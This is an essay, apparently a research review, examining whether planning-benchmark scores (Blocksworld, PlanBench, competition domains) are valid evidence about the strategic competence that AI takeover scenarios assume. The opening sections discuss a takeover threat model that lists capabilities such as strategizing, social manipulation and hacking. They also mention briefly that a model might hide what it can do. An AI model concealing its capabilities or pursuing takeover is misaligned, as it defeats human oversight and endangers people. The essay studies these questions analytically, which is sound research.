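# Do formal planning benchmarks measure the strategic competence that AI takeover scenarios assume?

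## The inference from planning scores to takeover risk

A formal planning benchmark is a set of puzzles that test whether a computer system can find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers write every situation, action and goal in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that a program can check any proposed plan. Researchers long used these puzzles mainly to compare specialised planning programs, but since 2022 they have also tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on them.

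A separate literature concerns AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. In many takeover scenarios, an AI system outplans the people who try to stop it, so some writers have treated planning scores as evidence about takeover risk. Their reasoning depends on strategic competence, which is the ability to form, pursue and revise plans for a loosely specified goal in a partly observed world where other agents respond. The low-score inference is that a system with a poor benchmark result is a weak strategist, and the high-score inference is that a system with a good result is a capable one.

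### The inference in 2023 and 2024

Subbarao Kambhampati (2023), a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, made an early version of this inference as a joke. In a Twitter thread in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote that anyone afraid of a murderous GPT-4 could snuff it out by asking it to solve a simple planning problem. He repeated the line in a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, where he described it as tongue-in-cheek and blamed the widespread talk of existential risk at the time.

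*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 tasks from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 of them, or 34%. Its average across all the puzzle types in the study was about 12%. When the names of the actions and objects were replaced with random ones, which left the structure of each task unchanged, GPT-4 solved only 12 of the 600. Such renaming does not hinder ordinary planning programs. Kambhampati, a co-author, concluded that GPT-4 was mostly retrieving approximate matches from its training text.

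His serious claim was only that nothing in the studies showed GPT-4 generating executable plans by itself. He also thought that language models could be useful in planning when a separate program checked or repaired their suggestions, so his results don't settle whether larger systems that include a language model can plan.

The following year Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), made the argument in earnest in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, drew up a list of seven characteristics that an AI system might need for a takeover that ends in catastrophe. Six are capabilities: intelligence amplification, strategizing (roughly, planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition), social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The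 seventh is having dangerous goals. He combined them in a deliberately simple formula:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

Here R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the system is able to take over, and P_K is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it is able. P_T depends on the six capabilities. Because R is the product of P_T and P_K, a P_T close to zero keeps the risk low whatever the system's goals are. Evidence that a model cannot plan can therefore substantially lower the estimate of R by lowering P_T.

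Baum compared the language models of the day with each characteristic on the list. He found that they performed poorly at strategizing, which he called "arguably the single most important capability for takeover". He cited work by Valmeekam's group and by Kambhampati, and a 2023 report on GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues. His example, taken from that report, was that GPT-4 struggled to write sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, which requires some looking ahead. He judged the probability that the models were capable of takeover to be low, perhaps very low.

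Planning scores were only part of his case. He also saw large gaps in intelligence amplification, hacking and technology research, so his estimate would have less support without the planning evidence, but still some. He gave three reasons for not setting P_T at zero: the models might have undiscovered capabilities, nobody knows for certain which capabilities a takeover needs, and a model might be hiding what it can do. He also cautioned that much research on language models appears without peer review, and that his seven characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

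He was even less confident about later systems. Larger models might or might not close the gap. A language model might also be one component of a larger system. Meta's researchers, for example, built a program to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, by joining a language model to separate planning and learning algorithms. Baum thought such combinations might be the most viable route to a takeover involving language models.

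Baum recommended that governments and developers watch for growth in the capabilities on his list and treat it as a warning sign. That advice already implies that higher planning scores are evidence of greater takeover risk. Anyone who was reassured in 2024 by poor planning results, taking them as evidence of a gap, has to take much better results seriously as evidence that the gap is closing. Both Kambhampati's joke and Baum's estimate concern models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer models score far higher on the same kind of puzzle.

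### The premises

With its steps written out, the low-score version of the argument looks like this:

1. Gaining lasting control over humans would take a high degree of strategic competence.
2. Formal planning benchmarks measure how well a system plans inside their puzzles.
3. Planning inside the puzzles and planning a takeover draw on the same ability. **(The premise under test.)**
4. A given system scores poorly on the benchmarks.
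5. Therefore that system lacks the strategic competence that a takeover would take.

The claim that takeover needs strategic competence is plausible, and Baum found it hard to imagine a takeover without significant strategizing. The claim is less secure for gradual scenarios, in which people hand over the economy and its infrastructure piece by piece to many AI systems, none of which needs a master plan. The benchmarks measure planning within their own puzzles almost by construction, since a program verifies each plan, although memorised answers and formatting errors can distort the results. Recorded scores show whether a system does poorly, though they change with each new model. The premise that the puzzles and a takeover require the same ability is the one that needs an argument, because a system's success or failure at stacking blocks doesn't show that they do.

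In the high-score version, the system does well on the puzzles, which is taken to show that it has strategic competence. Concluding from this that the system could take over requires more assumptions than the corresponding step for a low score. If strategic competence is necessary for a takeover, a system that lacks it can't take over. But a strategically competent system may still lack the other capabilities on Baum's list, or any goal that would lead it to try.

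"The same ability" is also ambiguous. It could mean that solving the puzzles is one component of strategy, as arithmetic is one component of accountancy. Failure at the puzzles would then be evidence against strategic competence, while success would show only that one component is in place. Or it could mean that puzzle-solving and strategy both improve with a general capacity for reasoning. High and low scores would then both be informative, but only while the two abilities remain correlated. A developer who trained a model heavily on planning puzzles could raise its score without improving its strategic competence.

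### Construct validity

Psychologists were dealing with this kind of problem long before language models existed, because they too use short artificial tests to draw conclusions about abilities that nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is said to measure. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of it.

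They explained it with an invented example. Suppose that scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, in which case high scorers should sweat less when the threat is economic. The researcher works out where the explanations predict different results and tests those cases.

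GPT-4's Blocksworld score dropped in the renaming experiment. New names should have made little difference if GPT-4 had been working out its plans from the stated rules, but they should have lowered its score if it had been matching the tasks to familiar text. The drop is strong evidence against reading the original score as a sign that GPT-4 was planning from the rules, though random names might also have made the tasks harder to read, which is unrelated to planning.

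In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick stressed that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same result can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. GPT-4's score of 206 out of 600 supports the claim that GPT-4, prompted in that way, could not reliably solve small Blocksworld tasks. It is much weaker evidence about how well GPT-4 would conduct a long campaign of deception, however well the researchers built the benchmark.

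Messick also described how scores can mislead. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability. It may also be too hard or too easy for reasons unrelated to the ability. A science exam that penalises slow readers gives some candidates scores that are too low, and a reading test gives scores that are too high to candidates who already know the passage. Planning benchmarks can have all of these problems. Valmeekam and colleagues marked an answer as incorrect when their software could not reasonably extract a plan from it, so a sound plan in unusual wording could in principle have counted as a failure. Blocksworld is also among the most popular examples in the planning literature, so models have probably seen many similar tasks in training.

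Evidence for construct validity comes in several forms, and each can be applied to planning.

**Content validity** is the degree to which a test's items are a fair sample of the domain the tester cares about. Several hundred Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks may be a fair sample of small Blocksworld tasks, but they are a poor sample of strategic problems because they include no other agent that hides information or changes its behaviour in response to the planner.

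**Criterion validity** is the degree to which test scores correlate with a criterion, the outcome outside the test that they are supposed to predict. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but that the score on a block test may still predict something the employer does care about. If the models that solved the most Blocksworld puzzles also later managed a three-month project best, the puzzles would have some criterion validity for project management, however little the two resemble each other. For takeover itself, there is no criterion to check scores against. GCRI's *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, a plain-language summary of Baum's article, acknowledges that no AI system has ever taken over the world, so there is no direct evidence about what it would take. Cronbach and Meehl held that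 researchers must investigate construct validity whenever no criterion is fully adequate.

**Convergent validity** is agreement between different methods of measuring the same ability. A researcher could rank a dozen models by the number of puzzles they solve and again by their results in negotiation games against people. Similar rankings would support the shared-ability premise. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) emphasised that agreement between two methods is stronger evidence the more the methods differ.

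A test has **discriminant validity** if its scores don't correlate strongly with scores on tests of something else. If puzzle scores correlated as strongly with grade-school arithmetic scores as with results in negotiation games, there would be little reason to think they measure strategy in particular.

Campbell and Fiske cite a 1936 study of a social intelligence test as a cautionary case. Three subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary with social content correlated with each other at only .23 to .31. Each correlated at least as well with a general mental-ability subtest of the same type, at .31, .48 and .47. The type of exercise mattered more than the supposed social ability, and the results failed to establish social intelligence as a separate trait. Correlations between language models' test scores could be misread in the same way. Newer models tend to outdo older ones on nearly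 every kind of test, so a correlation between puzzle scores and some measure of strategy might reflect little more than general progress.

AI researchers check such things unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how the creators of language-model benchmarks justify them. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers read the rest and kept 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded how its creators defined the ability it tests, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

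Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. That figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% relied at least partly on constructed tasks, which is where formal planning puzzles most naturally fit. About 31% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most for takeover risk.

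The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement was moderate, at .52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. The review also does not analyze planning benchmarks separately, so it gives a base rate for the field but does not assess Blocksworld itself. Still, the base rate gives readers reason not to assume that someone has already checked the link between a benchmark and the ability in its title.

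### How far a score should move an estimate

Validity is a matter of degree, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI systems are strategically competent, so a randomly chosen system has a 0.2 probability of being competent. If 60% of the competent systems and 10% of the others score high on a planning benchmark, 120 of the 200 high scorers are competent. A high score therefore raises the probability of competence from 0.2 to 0.6. Of the 800 low scorers, 80 are competent, so a low score lowers the probability to 0.1.

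The likelihood ratio is the share of competent systems that get a certain score, divided by the share of other systems that get it. It is 0.6/0.1, or 6, for a high score and 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for a low score. Multiplying the prior odds of competence by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however high or low the score is.

Now suppose that half of the other systems also score high, perhaps because they have practised on similar puzzles. The high scorers then include 400 of these systems and the same 120 competent ones, so a high score raises the probability of competence only to 0.23. The score is weaker evidence because more systems can do well on the test without being competent.

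The table adds two further cases, again with a prior of 0.2 and invented shares.

| Competent systems that score high | Other systems that score high | Probability of competence after a high score | Probability of competence after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.15 |

If 95% of strategically competent systems and half of the others score high, a low score is close to decisive evidence against competence, while a high score is only weak evidence for it. We would expect roughly this pattern if strategy required puzzle-solving but many poor strategists could also solve puzzles. If only 30% of competent systems and almost none of the others score high, a high score is strong evidence of competence and a low score barely matters. Because the two inferences can differ this much in strength,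 an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

The low-score inference is weak if many capable strategists would fail the puzzles, for instance because they handle real situations well but lose track of long lists of formal conditions. The high-score inference is weak if many poor strategists would pass. A conventional planning program, for example, easily solves Blocksworld tasks whatever the objects are called, but has no strategic competence. To find out how many language models resemble it in this respect, researchers would need a measure of strategic competence that does not depend on the puzzles.

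## What a formal planning benchmark contains and how it is scored

### The parts of a planning task

A formal planning task consists of facts, actions, an initial state and a goal. A fact is a simple statement that is either true or false, such as "block C is on block A". A state is a complete record of which facts are true at one moment. Every action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. A valid plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when it is taken, that leads from the initial state to a state where all the goal facts are true.

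Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark of the same name, write a task as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩. I is the initial state, G is the goal, and D is the domain, which consists of the possible facts and actions. If the preconditions of an action a are all true in state s, the action leads to the state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) is the set of facts that a makes false and add(a) is the set of facts that it makes true. All other facts stay as they were.

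Drew McDermott and colleagues designed PDDL, the standard notation for planning tasks, for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which defines the types of object, the relations between them and the actions, and a task file, which names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Researchers can therefore write one domain file and generate thousands of tasks for it.

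Blocksworld has four actions. A single hand moves the blocks one at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x | All three preconditions |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
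| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear | All three preconditions |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | Both preconditions |

In PDDL, the last of these looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
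               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The terms with question marks are placeholders for any two blocks.

### A worked example

Suppose that block C is on block A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No plan can be shorter, because each of the three blocks has to move at least once and every move takes two actions.

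The order of the subgoals matters. Suppose a planner (a program that searches for plans) pursues "A on B" first and ignores the other subgoal. It moves C to the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. To move B onto C, the planner must first take A off B, which undoes the first subgoal. It then moves B onto C and puts A back on B. The whole plan takes ten actions.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The planner can stack B on C, but C is still on A. This leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three, which the planner has to dismantle to reach A. If it continues to treat the subgoals separately, it needs fourteen actions in total.

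This task is known as the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, and it caused trouble for early planning programs that dealt with one subgoal at a time. The six-action plan instead interleaves the subgoals. It removes C from A, which "A on B" requires, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

The anomaly is less demanding than its reputation suggests. Gupta and Nau (1991) concluded in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that the right algorithm handles it without difficulty. One simple method is to put every block on the table and then build the goal tower from the bottom up. Here, this produces the six-action plan, so a system can solve the anomaly without weighing one subgoal against another.

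A planner could also, in principle, map every possible state and look for a path to the goal, but the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501, and ten in almost 59 million. Nau and Ghallab point out in *Measuring the Performance of Automated Planning Systems* that even very simple planning problems can have far more states than the universe has particles. Planners therefore have to find a path while examining only a tiny fraction of the states.

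### The assumptions of classical planning

Blocksworld belongs to classical planning, the simplest and most studied type. Nau and Ghallab, who also co-wrote a standard textbook on planning, define it by eight assumptions:

1. The number of possible states is finite.
2. The planner has complete knowledge of the state (full observability).
3. An action has only one possible outcome in any given state (determinism).
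4. Nothing changes unless the planner's actions change it (a static world).
5. The goal is an explicit state, or set of states, to reach.
6. A plan is a single ordered list of actions, with no branches such as "if the door is locked, look for the key".
7. Actions take no time.
8. Planning happens before acting, and the planner ignores anything that might change in the meantime.

The assumption about goals means that a classical goal can't include a situation to avoid along the way or a quantity to maximize, such as profit.

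A later textbook, *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016), condenses the list into three groups: a finite and static environment, no explicit time and no simultaneous actions, and no uncertainty. It notes that a static environment rules out actions by anyone else. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* explicitly restricts its chapter on classical planning to environments with a single agent.

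Together, the assumptions remove any need for feedback. The planner knows the initial state and can predict the result of every action, so it can work out all later states in advance. Someone could carry out the six-action plan without observing the result of any action.

Few real situations satisfy all eight assumptions, but classical planning can still be useful outside puzzles. Ghallab and colleagues argue that a classical model's errors may be acceptable if they are rare and have mild consequences, because a more realistic model can be much harder to build and reason with. Later versions of PDDL relax some of the assumptions by adding numbers and durations, but the best-known planning tests for language models mostly use the classical form.

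### How researchers score a plan

The assumptions also let a program mark plans automatically, because it can calculate the single outcome of each action. The usual program is VAL, by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox. It starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and, if they are true, updating the state. At the end, it checks whether every goal fact is true.

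A plan either passes or fails. If the second and third steps of the six-action plan were swapped, the hand would have to pick up B while holding C, and the plan would fail at that step even though it contains all the right actions. A thousand-step plan with one mistake near the end gets the same score as a random list of actions. Valmeekam and colleagues suggested partial credit as a future improvement to their benchmark.

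Coverage, the main measure, is the number of tasks for which a system finds a valid plan. Long and Fox, who organised the third International Planning Competition, list it with speed and plan quality as one of three important measures. Coverage depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since a set with many easy tasks raises every system's score. It also depends on how much time and memory each system gets. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave conventional planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The language models had one attempt at each task but ran on far more powerful hardware.

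Small differences in coverage are hard to interpret. *Comparing Planners* (Hill, Wissow and Ruml, 2024) reports that researchers commonly publish a table of coverage by domain and draw informal conclusions from it, because the field has no commonly used statistical test for whether one planner is better than another. A lead of ten tasks out of several hundred may therefore reflect little more than which tasks the researchers happened to generate.

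The simplest measure of quality is plan length, the number of actions in the plan. If some actions cost more than others, researchers add up the costs instead. Neither figure means much without knowing how good the best possible plan is, so some studies calculate an optimality gap:

optimality gap = (plan cost − optimal cost) / optimal cost

A shortest plan has a gap of 0. In the example above, the ten-action plan has a gap of (10 − 6)/6, or about 0.67, and the fourteen-action plan has a gap of about 1.33.

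To calculate the gap, researchers have to know the optimal cost, which is often hard to find. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, solved this by designing Blocksworld tasks for which a formula gives the answer:

C_opt = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1)

T is the set of target blocks, the blocks that must form the goal tower. The sum runs over all of them, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b at the start. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, unstacking it and putting it down. The lowest target stays where it is, and each of the others takes two actions to move into place.

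If two targets are in separate towers, one under three blocks and the other under two, clearing them takes 2(3 + 2) = 10 actions and moving one target onto the other takes 2(2 − 1) = 2, so the shortest plan has 12 actions. A larger scene does not always require a much longer plan. The smallest task in the researchers' "Grand Challenge" set has 50 blocks, but its two targets are under seven and three blocks, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

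The formula works only if no two targets start in the same tower. Otherwise, one block could cover both targets and the formula would count its removal twice.

### Any valid plan or a shortest one

Most headline results for language models come from satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts as a success, so a high score doesn't show that a system finds the best plans. In optimal planning, a plan counts only if it minimizes the number of steps or another specified measure. Bohnet and colleagues remark that recent benchmarks have concentrated on success rates and paid less attention to plan efficiency.

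An example from Valmeekam and colleagues shows the difference between a valid plan and an optimal one. A red block was on a blue one, a yellow block was on an orange one, and the goal was to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, moved the red block to the table, and then stacked the orange block on the red one. Moving the red block was unnecessary because nothing was on top of it. The plan took six actions when four were enough, an optimality gap of 0.5, but it was valid and counted as a success.

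Complexity theory, the study of how the difficulty of problems grows with their size, helps explain why this matters. The classic result concerns STRIPS, a planning notation from the early 1970s in which actions have preconditions and effects much like those in the Blocksworld table. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving them.

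A short task description can require an extremely long plan, which helps explain why planning can be so hard. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Planning can be hard even when each action is simple. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bylander's result still holds when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The paper studies actions with one precondition and one effect, for which the exact complexity is still unknown.

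Bylander's classification puts satisficing and optimal planning at the same level, because deciding whether a plan of limited length exists is also PSPACE-complete. In some domains, however, such as Blocksworld, finding a valid plan is easier than finding an optimal one. A planner can put every block on the table and then rebuild, which takes at most four actions per block. For 477 blocks, the largest number in the tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, that is fewer than 2,000 actions, and finding them requires careful bookkeeping but almost no search. Corrêa and colleagues observed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, often using this method. A very long valid plan can thus show that a model keeps track of details reliably without showing that it weighed alternatives.

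Finding a shortest plan is much harder. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) proved that it is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. They traced the difficulty to deadlocks, which are circular chains of blocks in which each is in the way of the next.

Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is A on D and B on C. A can't go on D until B moves, and B can't go on C until A moves, so one of them has to be put on the table first. With four blocks, either choice works. In a large task, many of these circular dependencies can overlap, and putting one well-chosen block on the table may break several at once. The hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all.

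The restriction that makes Bohnet and colleagues' formula work also keeps their standard tasks free of deadlocks, so clearing each target and then building the tower always gives a shortest plan. An optimal score on these tasks therefore shows that a model avoids wasted actions, but not that it can solve the kind of problem that Gupta and Nau proved hard. Bohnet and colleagues also made a more difficult version with two targets in each tower, where this method can waste moves.

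Complexity results describe how difficulty grows with problem size in the worst case, so some tasks in a difficult domain can still be easy. For example, a computer can find a shortest plan for rearranging five blocks by trying every possibility.

### PlanBench

PlanBench contains eight kinds of test. Valmeekam and colleagues describe two of these, plan generation and cost-optimal planning, as actual planning problems, and the other six as simpler tasks related to planning.

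| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Plan generation | Find any valid plan |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find a valid plan with the lowest possible cost |
| Plan verification | Decide whether a given plan works and, if not, identify a fault |
| Reasoning about plan execution | Work out the state that follows a given series of actions |
| Goal reformulation | Solve an example task again when its goal facts appear in a new order, or when the list is longer or shorter |
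| Plan reuse | Solve a task for which the first part of an example plan is enough |
| Replanning | Find a new plan after an unexpected change |
| Plan generalization | Recognise the pattern in an example plan and apply it to a new task |

A PlanBench score means little unless the writer names the test. GPT-4's results on Blocksworld ranged from 28% for plan generalization to 87% for one version of goal reformulation. The model scored 206 out of 600 on plan generation, the result critics often quoted, and 198 out of 600 on the separate cost-optimal test.

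The replanning test comes closest to a world that changes by itself, but its world is still nearly static. In the Blocksworld version, the researchers run part of a plan until the hand is holding a block, then place that block on top of another. They tell the model exactly what has changed, and it plans again from a fully specified state. It does not have to detect the change or predict what might happen next.

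The original benchmark has 600 Blocksworld tasks and 285 from Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. A separate set of 500 Blocksworld tasks tests plan generalization. PlanBench contains about 26,250 prompts across all its tests and renamed versions. In the plan generation test, the prompt describes the rules in ordinary English and gives a worked example before the new task. Software then translates the model's answer back into formal actions for the validator.

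Corrêa and colleagues note that the Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and that their shortest plans have at most 16 actions. Five blocks allow only 866 states, including those in which the hand is holding a block, so a conventional program can examine all of them in an instant. Because these tasks need so little search, a failure is more informative than a success, which doesn't show how a model would cope when there are too many states to examine.

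PlanBench also includes obfuscated tasks, like those in the renaming experiment that GPT-4 mostly failed. These tasks replace the names of objects, actions and relations with either random strings or misleading words, which hides a task's meaning but leaves its structure unchanged.

### The competition tasks

The International Planning Competition (IPC) supplies much larger tasks. Researchers enter planning programs in tracks with different aims. In 2023, the Agile and Satisficing tracks had different winners. For their study of language models, Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 Learning track and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in total, with the same range of sizes as the competition's. They did not reuse the competition's tasks, to reduce the risk that the models had been trained on them.

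The table gives the largest task in each domain and the longest plan found by LAMA, a conventional planner. LAMA did not solve every task and is not guaranteed to find the shortest plan, so these lengths are only a rough guide to how long the plans need to be.

| Domain | The job | Largest task | LAMA's longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 252 |
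| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 899 tiles | 62 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 1,438 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 29 rovers | 1,194 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked positions | 78 boxes | 860 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 474 spanners | 21 |
| Transport | Deliver packages across a road network | 49 vehicles | 212 |

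Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had to find any valid plan without using other software. PlanBench instead gives English descriptions and a worked example from the same domain, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

Corrêa and colleagues regard planning as an ideal test of reasoning because programs can verify the answers, the difficulty ranges from trivial to extreme, and the domains are varied. However, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) considered many classic planning benchmarks poorly suited to evaluating agents built on language models, so their survey, *PLANET*, concentrates on recent ones. It covers PlanBench as well as tests of web navigation, travel planning and games against other players.

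In 2004, Nau and Ghallab concluded that conventional planners' competition results did not predict their performance in real applications. IxTeT did poorly in the 2002 competition, but researchers were using it successfully to plan robot movements, which most of the other entrants could not have attempted. SHOP2, one of the best performers that year, was also proving useful to companies and government laboratories. These examples give some reason for caution about competition results, but they are few and not a systematic comparison. They also concern programs with fixed abilities, some of which could not even represent the real problems. Language models can at least attempt any problem that can be described in words, so the link between their puzzle scores and their practical performance could be stronger or weaker than it was for those programs.

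## What language models' scores show about planning inside the puzzle

A puzzle score can be evidence about strategy only if it reflects planning inside the puzzle. A language model that returns a valid plan may have worked it out from the stated rules, remembered a published solution, or recognised a famous puzzle and followed a known method. VAL accepts the plan in each case, so researchers have to vary the tasks to tell these possibilities apart.

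### The retrieval explanation

Kambhampati's group began testing language models on competition puzzles in the summer of 2022, with GPT-3. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and GPT-4 did better still. In his column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati asked whether the improvement came from planning or from better recall. He compared the models to job candidates who are asked why manhole covers are round. When the question was new, it revealed something about a candidate's reasoning, but now that it is famous, a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised on interview questions. Language models can practise on far more of these questions than any person.

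His answer was recall, which he called "approximate retrieval". He argued that planning takes both knowledge of the available actions and the ability to assemble them into a sequence in which no step spoils another. Language models have plenty of this knowledge, which is enough for a convincing wedding plan because nobody checks whether the steps would work in that order. GPT-4 mostly failed in Blocksworld, where the order is checked, especially with random names.

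Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names more finely. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks at five levels of renaming. It solved 27 tasks with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. The shortest plan for each task stayed the same, so the renaming caused the decline. The model never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions.

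This shows that names matter, but not why. Qwen kept more than half of its successes when every name was meaningless, so it probably didn't depend entirely on familiar wording. But some of those successes may have been trivial, because the goal was already true at the start in about one in eight of the Blocksworld tasks that the researchers could label with a shortest plan.

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model (a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers). *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested o1 and eight other models on 93 tasks from five competition domains. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, a reasoning model from Anthropic, did best, each solving 63.4% of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning solved 58.1%.

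The competition tasks dated from 2000 to 2014, so the models could have seen solutions in training, and the study could not separate reasoning from recall. Most models, including those without special training in reasoning, did well at moving lift passengers, and Goebel and Zips suspected that the training text covered that domain. All the models struggled with a bartending domain, in which a robot has to keep track of clean glasses and free hands.

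### Results on newly generated tasks

Because the 360 tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues are new, language models are less likely to have solved them by recalling published solutions. In the 2026 version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The study's versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are dated only four months apart, in April and August 2025. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not, which suggests that the extra reasoning accounts for much of the difference in their scores, although the models also differ in other ways. The increase from 20 to 205 is far too large to be due to chance in which tasks the researchers generated, but the lead of 11 tasks over the best classical planner is too small to mean much.

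The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. The table includes two models from the first version of the study, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*.

| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 6% |

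GPT-4 had lost 94% of its successes in the 2023 Blocksworld experiment. The tasks and prompts differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the contrast is large. A model that depended on familiar wording could not have solved 231 new tasks written in random strings.

The small net losses combine larger gains and losses within domains. When names were replaced with random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 fewer lift tasks and 13 fewer sandwich tasks, but nine more spanner tasks and seven more Blocksworld tasks. Random strings are unlikely to have made Blocksworld easier, and the model attempted each task only once, so some of these changes are probably chance. An overall loss of nine or 14 tasks is therefore an imprecise measure of how much a model depends on names. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes out its working)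 on the renamed tasks it solved, so it could apparently make up for the lack of meaningful names with extra reasoning.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) instead presents the remaining drops as confirmation that recent progress rests on knowledge of the world and not on symbolic search. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks without meaningful names, so the names helped it. But they cannot explain the 152 tasks it solved without them. Knowledge could still have helped with those tasks if the model recognised a puzzle by its structure.

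### An uneven profile

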